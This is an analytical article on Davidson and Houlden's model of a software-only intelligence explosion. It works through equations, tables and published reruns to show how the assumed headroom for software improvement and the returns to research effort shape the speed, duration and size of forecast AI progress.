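# How much the assumed room for software improvement changes forecasts of a software-only intelligence explosion

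## The simulated feedback loop and its assumed ceiling

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that improve AI software while the stock of computer chips stays roughly constant. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing hardware: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, the tools and prompts around a model (scaffolding), and techniques that let a model think longer before it answers.

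Researchers have built small mathematical models of a software-only intelligence explosion to estimate how fast it would go, how long it would last and how far it would carry AI. To get a forecast from these models, they have to assume how much software can improve before it reaches a limit, which is called the headroom. They usually give it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. Nobody has measured the headroom, so it matters how much the forecasts change with the assumed value, and whether they depend on it more than on the other large unknown, the returns to research effort.

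### Why progress could feed on itself

AI systems have begun to do AI research. According to figures from the developer Anthropic, cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. If AI takes over all of this work, better software will provide more research labour, because the same chips can run more, faster or smarter copies of the AI researcher. That added labour then improves the software again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

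New chips could create a similar feedback loop, but chip factories take years to build. A company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately, so modellers often study the software loop alone and hold hardware constant.

As the workforce grows, improvements also get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Researchers can't make either discovery again, and the next improvement of the same size takes more work.

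Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than the research needed for each doubling of efficiency. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, gives a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six papers, four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, and progress fizzles. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last (two, then three, then four and a half), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months,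 and they keep getting shorter.

Modellers use the returns parameter, r, for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Two hundred people working for a year count as twice the cumulative effort of a hundred.) Progress accelerates only while r is above 1. At the tipping point, where r is exactly 1, each doubling of software takes twice the research effort of the one before, and every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

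In the second version of the toy example, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The infinite series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … adds up to 8 months, so the equations fit infinitely many doublings into that time and give infinitely good software at the end of it. This kind of singularity isn't limited to the toy example. In the economist Charles Jones's standard growth model, ideas get harder to find and human researchers supply the labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) replaces the humans with AI labour equal to the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and shows that this change alone makes a singularity possible in a model that otherwise wouldn't produce one.

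Software can't improve without limit. No program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. So a simulation with r above 1 needs a rule that ends the acceleration. The usual choice is a ceiling, a level beyond which software cannot improve, but the equations don't determine where that ceiling should be.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents the model that makes the assumed ceiling most explicit, because the distance to it is one of only four numbers a user must enter. The simulation starts at full automation, which Davidson and Houlden call ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) and define as AI that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the chips stay the same and only the software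 changes.

Three equations describe the change:

```
rate of change of S  =  a · R^λ · S^(1−β)
R  =  (b·L)^α · (c·C)^(1−α)
L  =  d·S
```

S is the level of software, R the research input, L the cognitive labour that goes into research, and C the computing power available for experiments, which stays constant. a, b, c and d are scaling constants. The top line is the law of motion, and Tadepalli's model uses the same form. Its exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work when many work in parallel. When λ is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the pace of software progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software advances. In the middle line, α (alpha) sets the weight of cognitive labour relative to experiments. The bottom line makes labour proportional to software, which completes the feedback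 loop.

Together, the lines make the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα − β). Each doubling of software speeds up research through λα, because there is more labour, and slows it down through β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before.

Nobody can easily observe λ, α and β one at a time, so Davidson and Houlden repackage them into two quantities:

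- p = λα, the parallel-labour exponent: how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles.
- r = λα/β, the returns parameter described above.

Since β equals p/r, the exponent β − λα becomes p(1/r − 1), so each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by 2^(p(1/r − 1)). When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. The value of r therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and r and p together determine how sharply.

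Better software, represented by S, may mean more copies or smarter ones. Davidson and Houlden convert both into copies, so an improvement counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. Tadepalli objects to this family of models because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Davidson answered a similar complaint in the comments under the LessWrong post *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. He agreed that literal copies would stop helping at such numbers, but said that most of the "copies" in the model stand for gains in ability, which he expects to go on helping at a steady rate. He described these as two unrealistic assumptions that he hopes roughly cancel. This is hardly reassuring,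 and the conversion directly affects the estimate of r.

The assumed ceiling affects the simulation from the first doubling of software because it determines how fast r falls. Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount with each doubling, and they choose the amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling, where further progress is impossible. Halfway there, counted in doublings, r has lost half its starting value. They warn that this steady decline could be badly wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse early or hold up until just short of the ceiling.

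The whole simulation then comes down to four lines, repeated until the ceiling:

```
software       →  2 × software
time           →  time + doubling time
doubling time  →  doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
r              →  r − (starting r ÷ doublings to the ceiling)
```

### The first doublings in numbers

Running the four lines requires a starting doubling time and the number of doublings to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that software was doubling every three months before full automation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten that to six months to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then shorten it to three because a gain in training efficiency also improves capabilities, which makes it worth more than an equal gain in the number of copies. They also assume that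 half of recent AI progress came from software and half from hardware.

Headroom is measured in years of AI progress, where one year is the combined progress from hardware and software in a calendar year in the early 2020s. Four software doublings a year accounted for half of that progress, so a full year of progress from software alone takes eight doublings. A headroom of 11 years is therefore 88 software doublings.

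In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden convert years of progress into doublings at four a year. These are doublings of effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it). Elsewhere they count one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, so the footnote is consistent with eight software doublings a year. Four software doublings a year would not fit their results. The largest headroom they allow, 16 years, would then be 64 doublings, or eight years of progress at eight doublings a year. No run could then produce ten years of progress, but almost a fifth of their runs do.

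With the median inputs (an initial speed-up of 8, r of 1.2, p of 0.3 and headroom of 11 years), the first doubling after full automation takes three months divided by eight, or 11.4 days. The exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, which gives a multiplier of 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. Meanwhile, r drops by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, to 1.186. This raises the next multiplier to 0.968, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days. After 33 days, software is eight times better than at the start.

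This mild acceleration ends after about fifteen doublings, when r falls below 1. By then some 144 days have passed and the doubling time has reached its minimum of about 8.6 days. Each later doubling takes longer than the last. The first year brings about 35 doublings in total, or a little over four years of AI progress. If r had stayed at 1.2, the doubling times would have added up to 335 days, and the simulation would have reached infinite software before the end of the year.

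Other values of r soon produce quite different doubling times. With everything else unchanged, the second and third doublings take 15.6 and 21.4 days if r is 0.4, and 9.8 and 8.5 days if r is 3.6.

### The four input ranges and the baseline result

Since none of the inputs is known with any confidence, Davidson and Houlden run a Monte Carlo simulation: a computer draws a value for each input at random from a range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The share of runs with a given outcome serves as its probability. These are the default ranges:

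| Input | Low | Median | High | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, f | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns parameter at the start, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Headroom, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

A log-uniform distribution gives equal weight to equal ratios, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. A uniform distribution gives equal weight to equal differences. The draws are independent.

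The initial speed-up f is how many times faster software progress becomes at the moment of full automation. Thirty times as many researchers, each thinking thirty times as fast, supply 900 times as much labour, but research speeds up by much less because copies duplicate some of each other's work and experiments still need chips. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the extra researchers raise the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8 times. The faster thinking raises it by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times, because it doesn't add duplicated work. Multiplying the two gives an f of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers came out at 10, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and described it as conservative, partly because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easy gains before full automation arrives. They know of no good evidence for the value of λ, which drives p.

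To estimate r, they started with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They raised it to account for gains in capability and improvements made after training, then lowered it to account for fixed hardware and the approach of the ceiling. This gave 1.2, and they set the bounds at three times higher and three times lower. To estimate headroom, they assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would be 2 to 6 OOMs less efficient than a human lifetime of learning. They then added a partly guessed 4 to 10 OOMs for possible improvement beyond the human brain. They counted each OOM as one year of progress because effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year.

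More recent evidence suggests that r is somewhat higher than Davidson and Houlden's median. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, as reported by Chan and colleagues, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research, with wide uncertainty. In Davidson and Houlden's distribution, r starts above 1 in about 58% of draws, so in the other 42% or so, progress slows from the first doubling onward.

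With these ranges the simulation gives the following shares of runs:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of AI progress | 18% | 12% |

About three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and about three more between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. To make three years of progress in one year, software has to double 24 times. Ten years of progress takes 80 doublings. In 40% of draws, headroom is less than ten years of progress, so those runs can't get that far however high r is. Davidson and Houlden ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, so the figures for one year are best quoted as "about 60%" and "about 20%".

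All of these shares come from runs in which hardware never grows. Davidson and Houlden regard that as obviously conservative, because companies would keep buying chips during the explosion. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson guessed that ten years of progress might take six months with growing compute, compared with twelve months with fixed compute. He did not expect growing compute to make the explosion much bigger, because progress slows fairly quickly once r drops below 1.

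## How headroom and returns set speed, duration and size

Davidson and Houlden's percentages are based on how many years of AI progress fit into twelve or four months. Each model run also has a top speed, a duration and an end point, which extra headroom affects to different degrees. When the returns parameter r is high, extra headroom makes the top speed hundreds of times higher but leaves the duration almost unchanged. When r is near its median, extra headroom makes the explosion last longer but hardly any faster.

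### Five ways to measure the same run

Asking how big a simulated explosion is could mean asking for any of these outputs:

- **Peak pace:** the fastest rate of software progress in the run, as a multiple of the pace just after full automation.
- **Progress within a fixed window:** the number of doublings, or years of AI progress, that the run makes in 12 or 4 months.
- **Length of the fast phase:** the time during which software improves at least as fast as it did just after full automation.
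- **Headroom crossed in the fast phase:** the number of doublings in that time, or their share of all the doublings up to the ceiling.
- **Final level:** how good the software is when progress ends.

The final level is the easiest result to work out and the least informative. Nothing in the equations stops progress before the ceiling, so every run ends there, even if progress slows from the first doubling onward. An extra doubling of headroom therefore raises the final level by one doubling, whatever the value of r. The runs differ in how long they take to reach the ceiling, and for most values of r the last stretch is extremely slow.

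The result for a fixed window can also depend on when the window starts. Davidson and Houlden explain their summary figures in terms of "a 1 year period" with a given amount of progress, which could begin at any point in the run. At the median inputs, the choice of start makes no difference. Progress is already slower at the end of the first twelve months than at the beginning, so no later year can have more progress than the first. The choice matters if the explosion starts slowly, because progress may then peak in the second year or later.

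### Years, orders of magnitude and doublings

Headroom enters the equations as a number of doublings, N. Depending on which of Davidson and Houlden's statements one follows, a year of AI progress comes out as 3.3, 4 or 8 doublings:

| Basis of the conversion | Doublings per year of AI progress | Headroom of 6, 11 and 16 years, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows tenfold a year | 3.3 | 20, 37, 53 |
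| The conversion in their footnote | 4 | 24, 44, 64 |
| Software doubles every 3 months and supplies half of AI progress | 8 | 48, 88, 128 |

The footnote counts doublings of effective compute, and each of those is worth two doublings of software. (Four of them a year make a factor of 16, so the footnote is somewhat out of line with tenfold growth too.)

Lukas Finnveden reported an experiment in the comments under Davidson and Houlden's paper that helps show which conversion the published results use. He fixed r at 3.6, the top of its range, and left the other inputs random. The chance of ten years of progress within one year was about 60%, the same as the share of draws with more than ten years of headroom. With r that high, a run usually uses nearly all of its headroom within a year, so the match means that a year of headroom and a year of progress contain the same number of doublings.

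Finnveden's result alone is consistent with four doublings per year of progress in both places, but Davidson and Houlden's reported 57% chance of three years of progress in one year makes four unlikely. A rough calculation, with p and the headroom at their medians, gives a chance of about 54% if a year of progress has eight doublings and about 73% if it has four. So Davidson and Houlden's 6, 11 and 16 years correspond to 48, 88 and 128 doublings.

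Even so, the unit isn't perfectly consistent. An OOM of training efficiency is 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 software doublings if each doubling of training efficiency counts as two, whereas the simulation allows eight. At 6.6 per OOM, 6 to 16 OOMs would be about 40 to 106 software doublings, roughly a sixth fewer than the simulation uses. This error is small given how uncertain the headroom is, but it would matter for the ten-year results, whose 80 doublings would need 12 OOMs instead of 10.

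The number of doublings is a poor guide to what the resulting AI could do. Davidson and Houlden offer one way to convert doublings into capabilities, based on estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of progress, or 48 software doublings, would be a million-fold increase in effective compute. That might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. This is a guess based on several other guesses, but it gives some idea of how much a run that stops after 25 doublings would differ from one that continues to 50.

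### Where acceleration stops

The formulas and tables below show how headroom affects the model's other outputs. They are new calculations from the equations in Davidson and Houlden's paper and do not appear in the paper itself. They treat software as improving smoothly instead of one whole doubling at a time, which changes the peak pace by less than a tenth in the examples here.

Let r₀ be the value of r at full automation, and x the fraction of the headroom that software has crossed so far. Each doubling takes the same amount off r, so r is r₀(1 − x). A doubling also multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)), where p is the parallel-labour exponent. Adding up the exponents for all the doublings so far gives:

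```
pace ÷ initial pace  =  2^( p·N·[ x + ln(1 − x)/r₀ ] )
```

The first term in the square brackets, x, is the gain from having more AI labour. The second term is negative and represents ideas getting harder to find. If r₀ is above 1, the gain is larger at first. Close to the ceiling, ln(1 − x) falls without limit, so the second term always outweighs the gain eventually.

The pace stops rising when r falls to 1, at x = 1 − 1/r₀. Acceleration therefore ends after a sixth of the headroom if r₀ is 1.2, after 58% if it is 2.4, and after 72% if it is 3.6. These fractions don't depend on the amount of headroom, which only determines how many doublings they represent. At the median inputs, a sixth of the 88 doublings of headroom is about 15, which is also where the stepwise simulation reaches its fastest doubling.

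Putting that value of x into the formula gives the peak pace:

```
peak pace ÷ initial pace  =  2^( p·N·[ 1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀ ] )
```

N, the number of doublings of headroom, is in the exponent, so doubling it squares the ratio of peak to initial pace. At an r₀ of 1.2, 44 doublings give a peak 1.14 times the initial pace, and 88 give 1.14², or 1.31. At an r₀ of 3.6, the same change raises the peak from 29 to about 820 times the initial pace. Headroom therefore has a large effect on the peak if returns are well above 1, but little if they are only slightly above it. When r₀ is 1 or lower, there is no acceleration, so the peak is the initial pace.

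The exponent p multiplies N in this formula, so doubling p raises the peak as much as doubling the headroom does. Davidson and Houlden's range for p spans a factor of four, and their range for headroom spans a factor of 2.7. Across those ranges, p therefore affects the peak pace more than headroom does, although they label p "less important" than the other inputs.

### How much of the headroom the fast phase covers

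After the peak, progress slows, and at some point it is back at the pace it had just after full automation. That is the end of the fast phase. The pace there is 1 times the initial pace, so the exponent has to be zero:

```
1 − x  =  e^(−r₀·x)
```

Epidemiologists use the same equation for the final size of a simple epidemic. In their version, r₀ is the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune, and x is the share of the population infected by the end. As more people become immune, each patient infects fewer others, just as each doubling of software leaves less room for the next and lowers r. People also keep catching the disease after the number of patients has peaked, and software likewise improves a good deal more between its peak pace and the end of the fast phase.

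The equation can't be solved for x with ordinary functions, but a computer quickly finds the answer:

| Starting returns, r₀ | Share of headroom crossed when acceleration stops | Share crossed by the end of the fast phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or lower | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 80% |
| 2.4 | 58% | 88% |
| 3.6 | 72% | 97% |

The returns parameter alone determines the share of the headroom that the fast phase covers, and multiplying that share by the headroom gives the number of doublings in the fast phase. Adding ten doublings of headroom therefore adds about three doublings to the fast phase at an r₀ of 1.2, nearly ten at 3.6, and none at 0.8. The equation does not include N, p or the initial speed-up f.

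The share of the headroom that the fast phase covers changes most as r₀ rises from 1 to 2. Raising r₀ from 1.1 to 1.5 more than triples that share, while raising it from 2.4 to 3.6 adds only nine percentage points. In Davidson and Houlden's distribution, about 42% of draws have an r₀ below 1 and so have no fast phase. About 32% fall between 1 and 2, and 27% are above 2, where the fast phase covers at least 80% of the headroom.

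### Why high returns make the duration insensitive to headroom

The duration is the sum of the times that all the doublings take. The table below gives this sum for p = 0.3 and f = 8, which make the first doubling take three eighths of a month. The rows for 48, 88 and 128 doublings correspond to 6, 11 and 16 years of headroom. The rows for 24, 44 and 64 doublings correspond to the same numbers of years under the footnote's conversion.

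| Headroom, in doublings | Peak ÷ initial pace, r₀ = 1.2 | Peak ÷ initial pace, r₀ = 2.4 | Peak ÷ initial pace, r₀ = 3.6 | Fast phase in months, r₀ = 1.2 | Fast phase in months, r₀ = 2.4 | Fast phase in months, r₀ = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.08 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 44 | 1.14 | 7.4 | 29 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 48 | 1.16 | 8.9 | 39 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 1.22 | 18 | 131 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
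| 88 | 1.31 | 55 | 820 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 128 | 1.48 | 340 | 17,000 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

At an r₀ of 1.2, the pace stays close to its initial value, so every doubling in the fast phase takes roughly the same time. The phase therefore lengthens almost in proportion to the number of doublings of headroom. Raising the headroom from 24 to 128 doublings makes the phase more than four times as long.

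At an r₀ of 3.6, the fast phase lasts about three months in every row. With 88 doublings of headroom, the first 20 doublings take about 2.4 months. By then the pace is many times higher, and the next 59 take six days. Progress then slows sharply near the ceiling, and the last six doublings of the fast phase take nine days. If the ceiling were further away, most of the extra doublings would fall in the middle part, where each takes hours or minutes.

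Beyond about 50 doublings of headroom, adding more even shortens the phase slightly. The further away the ceiling is, the less r falls with each doubling, so progress speeds up sooner during the slow early doublings. If r stayed at 3.6, infinitely many doublings would fit into about two and a half months. The early doublings take up most of that time, so no amount of headroom can add much to it.

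For the same reason, the unit problem affects the peak pace much more than the duration. If someone takes 16 years of headroom to be 64 doublings instead of 128, then with an r₀ of 3.6 the duration changes by about a week, but the peak pace is wrong by a factor of 130.

The peak figures in the bottom right corner of the table are too high to take literally. With 128 doublings of headroom and an r₀ of 3.6, software would double about once a minute at the peak, which is nearly 70,000 times the recent pace of overall AI progress. Nobody can train a model or run a useful experiment in a minute, but the equations set no minimum time for either. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress won't be 30 times faster than its recent pace without a major paradigm shift, but they mean the average over a year. The headroom caps that average, since a run with only 16 years of room can't make more than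 16 years of progress in a year.

### What the initial speed-up changes

The initial speed-up f affects only the timing. If f is twice as large, each doubling of software takes half as long, and so does the whole run. The share of headroom crossed and the ratio of peak pace to initial pace stay the same, but the peak pace is twice as high relative to the pace before full automation.

The duration therefore depends heavily on f. At the median r, p and headroom, the fast phase lasts about 8.7 months with an f of 8, nearly three years with an f of 2, and a little over two months with an f of 32. Across the headroom range of 48 to 128 doublings, the duration varies only between 5.1 and 11.7 months, and at higher values of r it hardly varies.

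The definition of the fast phase leaves out another effect of f. Its threshold is the pace just after full automation, which is already f times the pace that human researchers had achieved. A run with an r₀ of 0.4 has no fast phase, because progress slows at once. But with an f of 8 and the median headroom, progress takes about eight months to fall back to the human pace. Software doubles about six times in that period, compared with the two or three times human researchers would have managed. The extra doublings are a modest gain, worth about nine months of AI progress.

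The explosion also lasts much longer under the lower threshold at the median inputs. Progress stays above the old human pace for about two and a half years and covers some 48 doublings, or six years of AI progress. Only 28 of these doublings occur in the fast phase. The choice of which pace marks the end matters when comparing durations from different models, because it alone can more than triple the duration.

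### Progress within twelve months

Measuring progress over a fixed window combines the effects of speed and size. A run may fail to make ten years of progress in one year because it is too slow, or because less than ten years of progress remains. The next table gives the number of doublings in the first twelve months, again with p = 0.3 and f = 8. Three years of progress is 24 doublings, and ten years is 80.

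| Starting returns, r₀ | Headroom of 48 doublings | Headroom of 88 doublings | Headroom of 128 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 35 | 41 |
| 2.4 | 46 | 81 | 117 |
| 3.6 | 48 | 87 | 126 |

In the top row, progress slows so quickly that the ceiling has almost no effect. At the median r₀, 2.7 times as much headroom produces 1.6 times as much progress in the year. In the bottom two rows, the run uses up nearly all its headroom within the year, so progress grows roughly in proportion to headroom, and raising r₀ further adds very little.

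The table also suggests why headroom should matter more for ten years of progress than for three. Even the smallest headroom in Davidson and Houlden's range, 48 doublings, is twice what three years of progress requires, so the ceiling can only hinder those three years by making r fall faster. At the median r and p, software progress has to become about 5 times faster at full automation to fit three years of progress into one. The figure is 6.6 times with 48 doublings of headroom and 4.6 times with 128. That difference is fairly small compared with the range for f, which runs from 2 to 32.

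Finnveden reaches a similar threshold in the comments under Davidson and Houlden's paper. If r stays at exactly 1, the pace never changes after full automation, and three years of progress in one year requires an f above 6. Those three years include both software and hardware progress, and software supplied only half of the old total, so software alone must advance at six times its old pace to triple that total.

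Ten years of progress is impossible with 48 doublings of headroom, however high r or f is. With 88 doublings, a run barely reaches it at an r₀ of 2.4 and gets less than halfway at 1.2. Even 128 doublings of headroom only bring the run at 1.2 to 41 doublings. So a run needs both ample headroom and high returns to make ten years of progress, unless f is very large.

The four-month results need no separate analysis because f only rescales time. A run makes as much progress in its first four months as it would in twelve months with a third of the speed-up, so four months at an f of 8 are equivalent to a year at an f of 2.7. At the median inputs, that is about 12 doublings, or one and a half years of AI progress. Results over a shorter window therefore depend more on a large f and an early acceleration, and extra headroom has less time to make a difference.

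### The last stretch before the ceiling

A run with the median inputs still has 69% of its headroom left when the fast phase ends. By then, progress has slowed back to one doubling every 11 days, and r has fallen to about 0.8. A doubling takes about 47 days once software has used half of the headroom, and around 50 years once it has used three quarters. In the stepwise version of the model, the last doubling would take more than 10^17 years.

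The last doubling takes less time when returns are higher. At an r₀ of 2.4, it takes about 12,000 years. At 3.6, it takes less than five months, so that run reaches its ceiling within a reasonable time. All three runs still end at the same level, 88 doublings above the starting point.

Part of this slowness comes from how r declines in the model. Davidson and Houlden chose a straight line down to zero, but research on a fixed stock of chips may behave differently. The final level would equal the ceiling under any rule that lets progress continue up to it, so a forecast of that level only repeats the assumption about headroom. The length of the fast phase and the progress within a year, however, depend on the path to the ceiling.

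## Results when only the headroom is changed

Three published tests change only the headroom in Davidson and Houlden's model. The paper plots three single runs, and Finnveden and Davidson each reported a Monte Carlo rerun in the comments. Finnveden removed the ceiling, and Davidson raised the upper bound of its range by six orders of magnitude. In both reruns, the chance of three years of AI progress within one year changed little, but the chance of ten years of progress within one year rose a lot.

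### Three runs with 7, 10.5 and 14 years of headroom

Davidson and Houlden plot software progress for headrooms of 7, 10.5 and 14 years. They write that progress "accelerates for longer and plateaus at a higher level" when the ceiling is further away. With twice the headroom, software doubles twice as many times before r falls to 1.

The model's equations show how large these effects are. The table gives results for the median values of the other inputs (an r₀ of 1.2, p of 0.3 and f of 8), with eight software doublings per year of AI progress:

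| Headroom, in years | Acceleration lasts | Peak ÷ initial pace | Progress after one year | Progress after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.1 months | 1.19 | 3.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 10.5 | 4.4 months | 1.29 | 4.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 14 | 5.6 months | 1.41 | 4.8 years | 7.9 years |

Doubling the headroom from 7 to 14 years lengthens the acceleration by two and a half months and raises the peak pace by less than 20%. It adds 1.3 years of AI progress in the first year and about 3 years of progress by the end of the fifth year.

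With these inputs, the run with 14 years of headroom has levelled off for practical purposes after five years, with almost half of its headroom unused. It has used 7.9 of the 14 years, and software now takes about seven months to double, compared with three months under human researchers before full automation.

### Removing the ceiling

Finnveden used the online version of the model to find out where the published percentages come from. When he removed the ceiling on software improvement and left the other inputs at their default ranges, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rose from about 18% to about 60%. He found the same 60% chance for any other number of years of progress, however large.

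He suggested that this is the chance that r starts above 1 (58% in the default distribution), and the equations support that. Without a ceiling, r keeps its starting value for the whole run. If that value is above 1, there is eventually a year with ten years' worth of progress, or even a thousand. If it is below 1, even the largest speed-up can't fit ten years of progress into one, unless r is very close to 1.

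The jump from 18% to 60% includes some explosions that start years after full automation. In a run with an f of 2, an r of 1.1 and the median p, the first doubling takes six weeks and each later one is only about 2% shorter than the last, so the run takes almost seven years to reach infinite software. It still counts as a success in Finnveden's test, because the year with ten years of progress can begin at any point in the run. If only the first twelve months after full automation counted, the chance without a ceiling would be about 47%, based on a rough calculation from the equations.

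Finnveden estimated that the ceiling lowers the chance of three years of progress in one year by only 5 to 10%, presumably meaning percentage points. Without a ceiling, the equations give a chance of about 65%, eight points above the published 57%. Most of the runs that reach this threshold only without the ceiling have a large initial speed-up and an r somewhat below 1. Removing the ceiling keeps r from falling further, so progress stays fast long enough to produce three years' worth in the first year.

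Removing the ceiling eliminates the point where software must stop improving and also stops r from declining. With a very distant ceiling, r still falls, so Finnveden's 60% is an upper limit on what extra headroom could do, not a forecast for any particular amount of it.

### Raising the upper bound from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude

Davidson's rerun followed from an addition mistake in the paper. To estimate how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of human learning, Davidson and Houlden listed several possible gains, each with a low and a high estimate. For example, a person takes in very little data relative to the size of the brain, which might be worth a factor of up to 100,000, or 5 OOMs. Better-quality data might be worth up to a factor of 300, or about 2.5 OOMs. Multiplying the factors means adding their OOMs, and the mistake was in the sum of the high estimates, which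 the paper gave as 12.

Finnveden added them up again:

```
5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1  =  14 OOMs
```

Davidson agreed and corrected the total. The correction didn't change the headline results, because he and Houlden had already cut the high end to 10 OOMs, partly to avoid counting some gains twice. He kept the 10, but he thought it worth checking how much the results depended on it. For the rerun he used 16 OOMs: the corrected 14, plus 2 in case some of the individual high estimates were too low. (He called 16 a reasonable choice, though it seemed too high to him.)

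These figures cover only the gains beyond human learning. Including the 2 to 6 OOMs for catching up with human learning, total headroom was 6–16 years before the change and 6–22 years after it. The median rose from 11 years to 14, but a quarter of the draws still had less than ten years of headroom.

Davidson reported these changes:

- The chance of three years of progress hardly changed, whether within one year or within four months.
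- The chance of ten years of progress rose by about 10 percentage points from a base of about 15%. The base is a rounded figure for both windows, which stood at 18% for one year and 12% for four months.
- The chance of 15 years of progress within four months went from about 0% to about 10%.

A calculation from the equations, with p held at its median, gives similar chances of ten years of progress in one year, about 17% with the original range and 26% with the wider one. If Davidson had used the corrected total of 14 OOMs without the extra 2, the chance would have been about 24%. The headline figure of "about 20%" is therefore partly a result of cutting the high end to 10.

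The three-year result probably did rise a little, but the same kind of calculation puts the increase at about one percentage point, which is no more than the random variation between Monte Carlo runs. Davidson and Houlden give the baseline chances as 57% and 18% in their main results and 56% and 17% in an appendix.

### Why headroom matters more for larger outcomes

The difference between the three-year and ten-year results already appears in a single run. The next table keeps the median inputs and changes only the headroom, as in the plot, but gives the time the run needs to reach each amount of progress:

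| Headroom, in years | Time to 3 years of AI progress | Time to 10 years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.8 months | Never |
| 14 | 7.1 months | About 190 years |
| 16 | 6.9 months | About 25 years |
| 22 | 6.7 months | 3.2 years |
| No ceiling | 6.1 months | 10 months |

The runs start out nearly the same. Over the first 24 doublings, or three years of progress, r falls from 1.2 to about 0.7 with 7 years of headroom and to about 1.0 with 22 years. This difference changes the pace too little and too late to matter much, so the time to reach three years of progress varies by less than three months across the table.

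Ten years of progress takes 80 doublings, and by that point the runs give very different results. The run with 7 years of headroom can't reach 80 doublings. The run with 14 years has to use 71% of its headroom to reach them, by which point r has fallen to about 0.34 and progress has almost stopped. With 22 years, the same 80 doublings use only 45% of the headroom, and r is still about 0.65.

A ceiling has little effect on progress that ends well short of it, and the effect becomes severe only when the progress uses a large share of the headroom. Even with 16 years of headroom, the most in the default range, ten years of progress uses 63% of it, while three years uses less than a fifth.

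None of the runs with a ceiling in this table makes ten years of progress within one year. In the Monte Carlo results, that takes an r₀ above the median or a very large f. The amount of headroom determines how far above the median r₀ has to be:

| Headroom, in years | Lowest r₀ for 3 years in one | Share of draws above it | Lowest r₀ for 10 years in one | Share of draws above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
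| 6 | 1.13 | 53% | Impossible | 0% |
| 11 | 1.00 | 58% | 2.3 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.97 | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 22 | 0.95 | 61% | 1.4 | 44% |
| No ceiling | 0.90 | 63% | Just above 1 | 58% |

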